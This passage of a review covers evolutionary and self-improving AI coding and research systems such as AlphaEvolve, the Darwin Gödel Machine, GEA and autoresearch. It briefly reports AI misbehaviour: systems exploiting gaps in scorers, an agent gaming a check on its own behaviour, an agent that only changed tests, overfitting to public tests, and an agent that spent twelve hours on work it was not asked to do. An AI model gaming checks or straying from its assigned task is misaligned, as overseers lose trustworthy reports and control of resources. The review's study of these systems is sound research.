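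The experiments used about a million samples from the language model. In eight dimensions, 4 of 140 runs found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. In a related search, FunSearch raised the lower bound on the growth rate of the largest sets, as dimensions are added, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program and noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically, in four groups of three. They then restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202, so about four-fifths of the total gain came after people had read the code.

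FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. On test problems with more items than any used to select it, one rule needed 2.5% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.9% more for a widely used rule.

### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language. AlphaEvolve also uses stronger language models and needs thousands of samples instead of millions, so the scorer can spend hours on each program.

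The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes the code that scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a parent program and several others from the archive. The prompt contains their code and scores, along with instructions and any background the user provides, such as equations or papers.
2. A language model proposes edits to the parent, each giving the exact lines to find and the lines to put in their place. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many quick suggestions, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
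3. The scorer works in stages. A new program first gets a small, quick test, and only programs that do well go on to harder and more expensive ones.
4. Promising programs enter the archive, which combines ideas from island models and MAP-Elites.

One of the paper's examples is a program that trains a network to classify images. The parent's network has three blocks of layers and classifies 86.2% of images correctly. The prompt also shows a simpler program that reached 79.6%. The language model suggests that the network is too small, and its edit doubles the number of blocks to six. The edit also adds weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small and can help it classify new images correctly.

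The paper's example ends there, so the rest is invented. Suppose the new program passes a short training test, goes on to full training and reaches 89%. In the second cycle, AlphaEvolve draws it as the parent, and the prompt shows it next to the 86.2% version. The language model proposes four wider blocks instead of six. This program has shorter code but reaches only 88%, so it would lose to its parent in a single pool. *MAP-Elites* would keep it if program length were one of the grid's features and no better program of that length existed. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length as an example of such a feature. A later prompt could then show both designs, and the model might combine them.

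AlphaEvolve can also select programs by several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when the user cares about only one score, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the language model more varied examples.

### What it found

The textbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Apart from methods for special number systems, this was the first improvement in 56 years among methods that also speed up the multiplication of larger matrices. AlphaEvolve set records for 14 matrix sizes. The programs it evolved search for multiplication methods, and each program's score depends on the lowest number of multiplications it reaches and how often it reaches that number.

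AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that Google now uses to assign jobs to machines in its data centers. A poor assignment can leave a machine with free memory but no free processor time, so it can't take another job. A simulator scored each candidate rule on past workloads, and Google tested the best one on recent held-out workloads. The rule recovers on average 0.7% of the data centers' computing resources. It only ranks machines that another system has already judged able to run the job, which limits the damage a bad rule could do.

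AlphaEvolve also improved code used to train Gemini, the language model that writes AlphaEvolve's edits. The code multiplies large matrices in pieces, and AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule for choosing the size of the pieces. This made the code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

This is self-improvement in the sense that AlphaEvolve reduced the time needed to train a future version of Gemini, the language model it uses to propose edits. The existing AlphaEvolve did not become better at proposing edits, and its archive and selection rule stayed the same. The next Gemini would also be no more capable unless Google used the saved time to train it further.

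The gain was small partly because this code took up only about 5% of training time, as the two percentages imply, so speeding it up could save no more than that. Each round is also slow, since faster training code helps AlphaEvolve only once a new model is ready. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that the feedback takes months. They suggest training future models on AlphaEvolve's results, which could improve the edits those models propose.

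To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. On the matrix task, results got worse in each of these cases:

- The language model always edited the starting program instead of later ones.
- Prompts contained no background on the problem.
- AlphaEvolve could change only one function.
- A single small model wrote all the edits.
- The language model could not revise its own instructions, which AlphaEvolve normally evolves in a separate archive.

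The first two changes also hurt performance on a second task, fitting as many equal spheres as possible around a central one. Each version had only three runs per target.

### Sixty-seven problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on several and fell short on others.

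The team usually used AlphaEvolve to evolve search programs, each of which had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far. One compute-heavy call to a language model could therefore lead to millions of tries that each took little compute. Programs that searched broadly might do best early on, and programs that made fine adjustments might do best later.

With 20 parallel threads, AlphaEvolve beat the previous record on one problem much sooner than with 2, but it made more calls to the language model in total, so it saved no money. On the same problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times more per token, so it was far cheaper overall. However, the cheap model failed to find the most elaborate solutions to a harder problem. Some runs that mixed in a cheaper model beat runs that used only the best models, possibly because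 the weaker model added variety.

The way people posed a problem could decide the outcome. One task was to find small *Nikodym sets* in a grid of q × q points. In such a set, every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. At first, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out at most about q log q of the q² points. The team then told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without saying how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found much better sets and eventually reached that size. For q near 10,000, that means leaving out roughly ten times as many points, ignoring constant factors. The team could give this hint because mathematicians had already solved this case, but on an open problem nobody would know whether such a hint was true.

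AlphaEvolve's results also depended on the choice of score. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than the more obvious count of how many touch, because the count doesn't distinguish a near miss from an arrangement that is far from working. In other cases, AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in the scorer. For example, a scorer might check only at certain points that a function is positive, so the function could be negative between them.

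Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. They needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Users may be able to write a first version of a problem quickly and still need much longer to find one that works.

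### Open versions and variants

OpenEvolve is an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve, with islands and an archive similar to that of MAP-Elites. Other systems allocate the search budget differently.

ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, tries to waste fewer samples. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, give each program a weight that determines how often it becomes a parent:

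w = σ(λ(F − M)) / (1 + N)

Here F is the program's score, M is the median score, N is the number of offspring the program already has, and λ sets how strongly the score affects the weight. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the median. A median program with no offspring therefore has a weight of 0.5, and a program with nine offspring has a weight of at most 0.1, whatever its score.

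ShinkaEvolve also rejects near-copies of existing programs without running them, and it shifts work toward whichever language model has recently produced the largest improvements. Every few generations, a model summarizes what has worked and adds advice to the prompts. When packing 26 circles into a square, the system beat AlphaEvolve's result after trying about 150 programs. A strategy of always editing the best program did well at first but soon stalled.

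*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which builds on OpenEvolve, requests several different programs in each model call, so it pays for the long prompt only once. It starts with five programs per call. The number rises by two, up to seven, if three calls in a row on an island add nothing to its archive, and falls by two if all three add something. TurboEvolve can also sort solutions from earlier runs into groups of similar programs and start each island with a different group. With equal spending on model calls, it gave better and more consistent results than the systems it was compared with.

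Most edits in such systems still don't contribute to the best program found. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Each run had 100 iterations, but the best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the run. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite a study in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems.

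### AlphaEvolve in 2026

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%, and a logistics company used it to improve routing efficiency by 10.4%. These are selected successes, so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails to find an improvement.

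In July, Google made the system generally available to its cloud customers, 钟 (2026) reported in *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线* on the Chinese technology site IT168. The price depends on the size of the task and the length of the search. In Google's tutorial, the cloud service writes the programs, and the customer's own computer runs them and sends back the scores.

### The scorer stays fixed

The scorer has to use little computing time because the loop runs it so often. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each program, but scoring a thousand programs would then take 100,000 hours. They say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic scorer, which rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. FunSearch worked best with scores that showed how much better one program was than another, because a pass or fail gives the search little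 guidance.

A scorer that takes little compute must also be reliable. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from a set of coding contests on private, held-out tests. Two of the four systems overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems examined. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests.

POET and XLand changed their tasks as their agents improved. AlphaEvolve can revise its own instructions, and another system, EvoX, changes its search strategy during a run. In both cases, though, people choose the problem and the scorer in advance. Lange and colleagues suggest future work on systems that set their own objectives.

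## 2024 to 2026: agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs but leaves the agent that edits them largely unchanged. From 2024, researchers applied the same loop to the agent itself. Each member of the population is a harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a language model. Its score is the share of test tasks it solves with that model. The model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from changes to the harness. For example, an agent might gain a tool that replaces a few lines of a file instead of rewriting the whole file.

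An early example was *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), which Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune published in 2024. In ADAS, a *meta-agent* writes new agents as code, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to write better ones. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the meta-agent never changes. Even if ADAS discovers an agent that programs better than the meta-agent, the meta-agent still writes the next one.

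### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), each agent edits its own code, so there is no separate meta-agent. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, which described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this in practice for an agent built on a language model, so DGM tests each change instead. A new search tool, for instance, may help one model and make another perform worse.

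A run starts from an archive with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files.

1. DGM picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chances rise roughly in proportion to its score and fall with the number of children it already has, but never reach zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. It receives that proposal as a programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code.
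4. DGM tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 of these cycles on each of two benchmarks. *SWE-bench Verified* contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and *Polyglot* contains 225 exercises in several programming languages. The share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. The changes included better editing tools and ways to handle long contexts.

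Two further experiments each removed one part of the method. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, much like the meta-agent in ADAS. In the other, there was no archive, so each agent built on the most recent version. The full DGM beat both. The first comparison suggests that agents that got better at programming also got better at improving agents. The second suggests that the latest version is often not the best one to build on. SICA, a similar system, had trouble with this. Its creators reported that early edits biased later ones and progress levelled off, according to *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

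DGM's researchers also caught an agent gaming a check on its own behavior.

### Good agents can be poor ancestors

DGM assumes that an agent with a high score will also be good at improving itself. But the benchmark measures how well an agent fixes other people's software, while a parent has to find and fix weaknesses in its own code. One edit might raise the score by 3 points but leave the code so tangled that later edits break it. Another might not raise the score at first but make the agent record its failures in more detail, which would help its descendants see what to fix.

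The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore judges an agent by its *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out the rule in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. If the members of a clade have together succeeded at S task attempts and failed at F, HGM draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + S), κ(1 + F))

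and the agent with the highest draw produces the next child. The draws center on roughly the clade's success rate, and they vary less as the number of attempts grows. The constant κ sets how much they vary overall. Here is an invented example with κ = 1:

| Agent | Its own successes | Its descendants' successes | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 50 | 60 of 150 | 0.45 |
| B | 25 of 50 | 90 of 150 | 0.57 |
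| C | 5 of 10 | No descendants yet | 0.50 |

Agent A has the best score of its own, but agent B almost always draws a higher number because B's descendants have done better than A's. There is little evidence about agent C, so its draws vary widely and are higher than B's about three times in ten. This gives new agents a chance to be tried.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarizes a theorem about HGM: under certain assumptions, knowing the true long-term value of every clade would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. HGM can only estimate this value from the descendants produced so far. Pooling their results can also undervalue a clade with one excellent member and many poor ones.

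Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, compared the two systems by running each three times with the same model and starting agent. After about 800 task attempts, HGM's agents solved 88.3% of 60 tasks from the harder benchmark *SWE-bench Pro*, and DGM's solved 86.7%, a difference of one task. In this comparison, judging whole clades mostly saved time, as HGM took 16 hours and DGM took 43. HGM also made about 59 attempts at self-modification, compared with DGM's 25, because it doesn't run the same number of tests on every agent.

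### Sharing between lineages

In DGM and HGM, a useful tool invented on one branch can't reach the others, which have to invent it again. *Group-Evolving Agents* (GEA), from February 2026, lets agents from different branches learn from one another's records. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, choose parents by

score(i) = αᵢ √nov(i)

where αᵢ is the agent's success rate and nov(i) is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it. The distance depends on which tasks two agents solve:

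d(i, j) = 1 − (number both solve) / √(number i solves × number j solves)

If two agents each solve 25 tasks and have 20 in common, the distance is 0.2. An unusual agent can score higher than a stronger one. An agent with a success rate of 60% and a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12, while an agent with a success rate of 50% and a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.15.

The "group" in these experiments was the two agents with the highest scores. Each contributed its past code changes and the log of a failed attempt at a task. Both agents read all of this, and then each edited its own harness, which produced two children.

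GEA reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for DGM. Weng and colleagues ran the DGM baseline themselves and gave it twice as many rounds, so that both methods produced the same number of agents. They estimate that each method cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. Both methods switched to a stronger model partway through, so GEA's rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench probably doesn't come from the harness alone. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *MetaShare* that GEA's Polyglot score comes from a single run.

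The researchers also traced nine tools that had raised scores. GEA's best agent had eight of them and DGM's best agent had five. The DGM population had explored the other four, but on branches that didn't lead to its best agent. This supports the case for sharing, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing because GEA also chooses parents differently from DGM.

How agents work together may also matter. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) varied the makeup of teams and whether their members collaborated, conformed or competed. Letting agents evolve rarely helped by itself. The right arrangement scored up to 25 points higher than a strong agent that evolved alone, by shifting authority to the team's most capable member.

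### The gap between a population and its best member

Suppose one agent solves tasks 1 to 6 out of ten, and another solves tasks 4 to 9. Together they cover nine tasks, although neither solves more than six. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, call the share of tasks that at least one agent solves *population coverage*. In one of their GEA runs, on 60 tasks, the population covered 9 more tasks than its best agent solved.

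*Population-Centered Evolution* (PCE), from October 2026, tries to close this gap by comparing how the whole population handled a task. Of the 17 agents with records on one SWE-bench task, for example, six had solved it, ten had submitted nothing, and one had changed only the tests. Some earlier edits had allowed more retries, but this hadn't reliably prevented empty submissions. The comparison pointed to the code that ends an attempt, and a check of the parent's code showed that it could finish without producing a solution. The new agent checks for a missing solution and tries a limited number of repairs.

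Yan and colleagues reran GEA with the same models, starting agent and number of generations. These are average results on the 60 tasks used for selection, from two runs per method on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot:

| | GEA | PCE |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, population coverage | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| SWE-bench, best agent | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| SWE-bench, gap | 14.2 points | 10.0 points |
| Polyglot, population coverage | 100% | 100% |
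| Polyglot, best agent | 85.6% | 99.4% |
| Polyglot, gap | 14.4 points | 0.6 points |

PCE's best agents solved more of the tasks that the population covered, though the population didn't cover many more tasks. PCE also used 36% fewer tokens on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot, because its agents finished their attempts sooner. In a further test on Polyglot, summaries of every agent's record without a comparison between them had no clear benefit over the parents' records alone. Versions with the comparison ended between 98.3% and 100%, versus 90.0% to 93.3% for versions without it.

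However, part of the gap is probably luck. When Yan and colleagues tested GEA's best Polyglot agent five times, it solved 92% of the tasks on average but solved every task at least once. Even a population of identical agents would therefore cover more tasks than a single attempt by one agent. PCE's best agent from the same set of runs scored 100% during the search and averaged 96% when retested, so the true gap is wider than 0.6 points.

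### What to pass on

Other systems from 2026 pass on different things:

| System | What a new agent can draw on |
|---|---|
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Another lineage's attempt at the same task |
| MetaShare | Short descriptions of earlier changes and their effect on the score |
| DarwinX | Edits merged from several lineages |
| ELITE | Features chosen by reading the code of sibling agents |

The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) extends HGM. Besides learning from one failure at a time, an agent can compare its attempts at two tasks, or its own attempt with that of an agent from another lineage, without copying the other agent's code. Liu, Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. Suppose a task depends on six parts of the harness, one of which is broken. After one failure, a random guess at the broken part is right one time in six. If a second task fails for the same reason and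 depends on only two of those parts, a random guess between those two is right half the time.

With the same number of tests and edits, MGM raised an agent's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while HGM raised it to 77.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, MGM reached 78.3% and HGM 73.3%. Without comparisons between lineages, MGM reached only 74.6% on Polyglot, less than HGM, even though this version could still make every kind of edit that HGM makes. That difference is only about two tasks, and with so few runs it may be due to chance.

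MetaShare passes on much less. After each change, it records a short description, such as "add retry logic for malformed JSON", and how much the score rose or fell. The next agent sees up to five successes and five of the worst failures from elsewhere in the archive. A separate *auditor*, a language model that isn't given the task, suggests kinds of change that the search has neglected.

Bhutani and colleagues tested whether the failure records carry useful information or just make the prompt longer. On Polyglot, the full system solved 45% of tasks, compared with 38% when the failure records were shuffled and 28% with no shared records but the same number of proposed edits per round. However, the system could change which language model solved the tasks, and did so after 20 to 30 rounds. When it kept the original model, it reached 34%. About two-thirds of the 17-point gain over the version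 without shared records therefore came from changing the model rather than from using a given model better.

DarwinX, from the software company Salesforce, merges the edits themselves. It keeps a merged agent only if that agent solves every task that any of its parents solved. On a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks, four specialized agents each solved between 24 and 27 of 41 held-out tasks, and the merged agent solved 28, one more than the best of them. On a set of browser tasks, the system rejected every merge, and all the improvement came from ordinary edits along one lineage. The results so far are better evidence for careful selection than for merging.

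ELITE, the method Ren and colleagues propose, evolves agents without running the new ones on benchmark tasks. In each round, it makes seven different changes to copies of the same parent. A language model then reads the code, selects features that should work well together, and builds them into one new agent. Automatic checks confirm only that the agent runs properly.

Even so, ELITE raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6%, almost as much as DGM and HGM did, for about $8 in model fees, compared with $45 for DGM and $30 for HGM. Selection may have mattered so little because the language model could find large improvements to this simple harness without scores to guide it. In one run, six of the seven new agents already scored between 76.7% and 83.3% after the first accepted round of changes. The seventh fell to 3.3%, so choosing an agent at random would have been risky. Removing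 the automatic checks cut ELITE's final score to 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent's.

### Do the gains carry over?

A harness may score better because it is better in general or because it suits the tasks used to select it. Two papers tested this by running the finished agents, unchanged, on other benchmarks. Each row below uses a single language model, but the two papers used different models.

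| Evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | DGM | HGM | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% (ELITE) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% (ELITE) |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | Not tested | 13.3% | 26.7% (MGM) |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | Not tested | 43.3% | 55.0% (MGM) |

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the benchmark they evolved on but almost nothing on the other two. With a second language model they transferred somewhat better, gaining 0 to 8 points. ELITE may transfer better because it has no access to the scores and so can't adapt to them. In a single run where Ren and colleagues instead kept the highest-scoring of the seven new agents in each round, the score rose to 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but fell to 62.0% on Polyglot,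 slightly below the starting agent's.

DarwinX shows the same problem within a single benchmark. On the terminal tasks, its score rose from 50.5% to 100% on the subset used for selection, but only from 61.0% to 68.3% on held-out tasks. The agent that scored highest on the selection tasks did not score highest on the held-out tasks.

Its browser agent did far better. Zhang, Dai and colleagues evolved it on 300 artificial tasks and tested it on 1,260 separate ones, where its score rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, with any rule-breaking attempt counted as a failure. This is strong evidence of a general improvement, because the test used different tasks and a different scorer. The original agent also had a lot of room to improve, since it was designed for coding and had only recently been adapted to control a browser.

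Harnesses also transfer well to language models they weren't evolved with. PCE's harness raised the Polyglot scores of seven other models by an average of 25.7 points. A harness that MGM evolved with a small Qwen model raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on SWE-bench Verified from 45.0% to 75.0%. But both tests used the same 60 tasks as the search, so they don't show that the improvements would help with other tasks. PCE did beat GEA on three sets of held-out tasks, though these came from the same two benchmarks.

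### How recursive is it?

DGM is recursive in that each improved agent can write the next improvement. This works because the benchmark and self-improvement are both programming tasks. An agent that became better at reviewing papers, for example, wouldn't necessarily become better at editing itself. The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents or keeping an archive. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a harness written as code can in principle express any computation, but a fixed language model still has to write that code and use it well.

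Later systems let agents edit more of the improvement procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as systems that can change how they modify themselves. In Hyperagents, the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes belong to one program, so agents can rewrite both. MetaShare adds a shared memory with fixed rules to this system. Its median score matched or exceeded the original's in all five areas tested, including coding, reviewing papers and grading mathematics. Hyperagents could have evolved such a memory itself, but apparently didn't evolve one that worked as well.

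*Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether evolving the procedure helps. The system has one population of programs that solve a problem and another of *optimizers*, which are prompts that tell a language model how to improve programs. Several optimizers work on the same programs, and the optimizers that produce better results gain rating points, as in chess. The optimizers also rewrite one another.

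All versions had the same budget of 10 million tokens, adjusted for price, and the table gives average final scores, where higher is better.

| Version | Fitting spheres around a central one | Packing circles |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve, with one hand-written optimizer | 0.786 | 0.961 |
| 50 fixed optimizers | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| Optimizers that evolve, with random ratings | 0.739 | 0.964 |
| Full Escher-Loop | 0.963 | 0.987 |

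On the sphere problem, Escher-Loop needed optimizers that evolved and ratings that reflected results. On the circle problem, a fixed set of varied optimizers did just as well. On a third problem, Escher-Loop's best single optimizer did worse than the hand-written one, so what the system learned about improving programs didn't always carry over to a separate run.

Only one of these systems changes the language model itself. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (MASS; Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), copies of a Qwen model decide how to divide research tasks among themselves. The same model judges the results, and the researchers train it on the best attempts. The new model repeats the process. Over two cycles, its win rate against the original model on three test tasks rose from 53.9% to 69.9%, as judged by a stronger outside model. Its accuracy as a judge also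 rose, from 73% to 93%, although it had trained only on solving tasks.

MASS therefore improved both the model that does the work and the judge that selects its training data, which could make later cycles more effective. Two cycles are too few to tell whether progress speeds up. The benchmarks used for the other systems also make acceleration hard to see, because scores soon approach 100%. PCE reached a perfect score by the second generation of a twenty-generation run on Polyglot.

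## 2026: groups of research agents that share results

In 2026, researchers also had agents work on research problems whose best possible result was unknown. Most of these agents improve the method or program they are working on without changing their own harness. In many of the systems, agents read one another's results before deciding what to try next.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently, released autoresearch, a small project in which one agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. SkyPilot, an open-source project for running jobs on cloud computers, describes the loop:

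1. The agent edits the training code, for example by changing the learning rate or the number of layers.
2. It trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, the kind of chip used for training neural networks.
3. The scorer measures *bits per byte*, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on. Lower is better.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else.

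The agent may not change the file that holds the data and the scorer. Karpathy's announcement, which Garry's List reprints, says that the human works on the agent's written instructions while the agent works on the code. The system keeps only one lineage and no archive of alternatives, but the agent can learn from its failed experiments.

In one overnight run of 126 experiments, the score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697, according to VentureBeat. Accounts of a two-day run differ. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent kept 20 improvements from 700 experiments (about 3%), while BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* reports 29 from 276 (about 11%). One GPU can finish at most 576 five-minute experiments in two days, so the count of 700 may include changes that never got a full run, or the run may have used more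 hardware. When the software company Red Hat (2026) repeated the experiment on its own system, the agent kept 29 of 198 changes (about 15%).

Both accounts of the two-day run give a gain of about 11%. The improvements carried over to a larger model, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent checks every change against the same text, and one user asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" that text as a test, which is the problem Hu and Tang measured in their loops. The improvement on a larger model is some evidence that the gains were real.

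Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for automatically choosing a network's design and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because a language model can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Either way, the agent is improving a much smaller model rather than itself.

Leaving such a loop alone overnight is risky even when the scorer works. The chip company Cerebras left an agent to reduce a program's memory use and found the next morning that it had instead spent twelve hours of computing on how few of a model's weights are needed to maintain performance.

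### More GPUs, then more agents

SkyPilot gave one coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, 16 GPUs for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, about 700 of which gave valid results, and the score fell from 1.003 to 0.974.

| Experiments | Main changes | Score afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | Basic training settings | 0.981 | 0.022 |
| 200 to 420 | A wider network | 0.977 | 0.004 |
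| 420 to 560 | Settings for the wider network | 0.975 | 0.002 |
| 560 to 700 | The rule for updating weights | 0.974 | 0.001 |
| 700 to 910 | Combinations of settings | 0.974 | Almost none |

Three-quarters of the gain came from the first 200 experiments. Karpathy's overnight run had gained about as much, 0.028, from 126 experiments on one GPU, although the two runs started from different scores and probably used different hardware.

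The extra GPUs let the agent test 10 to 13 changes at once. For instance, it tried six network widths together and saw the trend immediately. SkyPilot estimates that one GPU would have needed 72 hours to reach the same score. The parallel run was therefore nine times faster, but it used 128 GPU-hours instead of 72.

The agent also noticed that three of the 16 GPUs were a faster model. The faster GPUs completed about 9% more training steps in the five minutes, which improved the score by about 0.005 without any change to the code, more than the wider network did. A loop that did not account for this difference could keep a worthless change because it happened to run on a faster GPU, and some of the improvement in the table may have come from the hardware. The agent started testing ideas on the slower GPUs and confirming the best two or three on the faster ones. SkyPilot puts the total cost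 at under $300, including about $9 for the language model.

Other people connected many agents. On a network called Hyperspace, 35 agents ran 333 experiments on the night of March 8, some on powerful GPUs and some on laptops. The agents on laptops couldn't rely on raw speed, so they concentrated on how to set a network's initial weights and keep its internal signals in a stable range. When one agent found a way to set the initial weights that lowered the error by 21%, 23 others adopted it within hours. A drop that large suggests a poor starting point, since Karpathy's overnight run had improved on its own starting point by only about 3%.

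VentureBeat also reports that in 17 hours the Hyperspace agents independently rediscovered techniques that human researchers had taken nearly eight years to formalize. However, many published papers describe those techniques, so the language models were probably trained on text about them.

BestHub reports that a larger project, autoresearch@home, attracted more than 80 agents, which ran over 2,300 experiments in four days. Whenever an agent beat the best score, its version became the new starting point for all the others, and agents could also read about failed attempts. The project thus combined a common pool with shared work. The totals for both projects show how much the agents did, but not how much sharing helped. Measuring that would require a comparison with agents that worked alone.

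### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic tested a group of agents on a problem in AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without always knowing the right answers. Researchers study a small version of this problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak language model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels.

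The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The student is the strong model, and its "best possible" accuracy is what it reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80%. A PGR of 0.23 then means the student reaches 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

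Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in an isolated sandbox but could post findings to a shared forum and upload code for the others. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions any number of times to a remote scorer, which returned a PGR.

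Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and costing about $18,000 in computing and model fees. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.75, rated a label as more reliable when similar examples had the same label, and trained the student only on the half of the examples with the highest ratings.

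The agents and the people did not have equal resources. Two people working around the clock for seven days would put in 336 hours, and the agents started with the code for the human-tuned methods. The agents' score is also somewhat inflated. Wen and colleagues say the test set had in effect become part of the search because the agents could submit without limit.

The better evidence comes from tasks not used in the search. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, after some tuning, scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. The code score was about double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor on code.

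The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The 0.5-point gain was within the range of chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives its PGR as 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect the method didn't work because they had measured the model's own preferences too crudely. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

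#### When nine agents had the same idea

Each of the nine agents had received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. The researchers also ran a team of nine without directions. Its members soon settled on similar ideas, especially *self-training*, in which a model learns from its own predictions. That team reached almost three times the human score, but fell well short of 0.97.

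To measure the loss of variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculated the *entropy* at each point in time:

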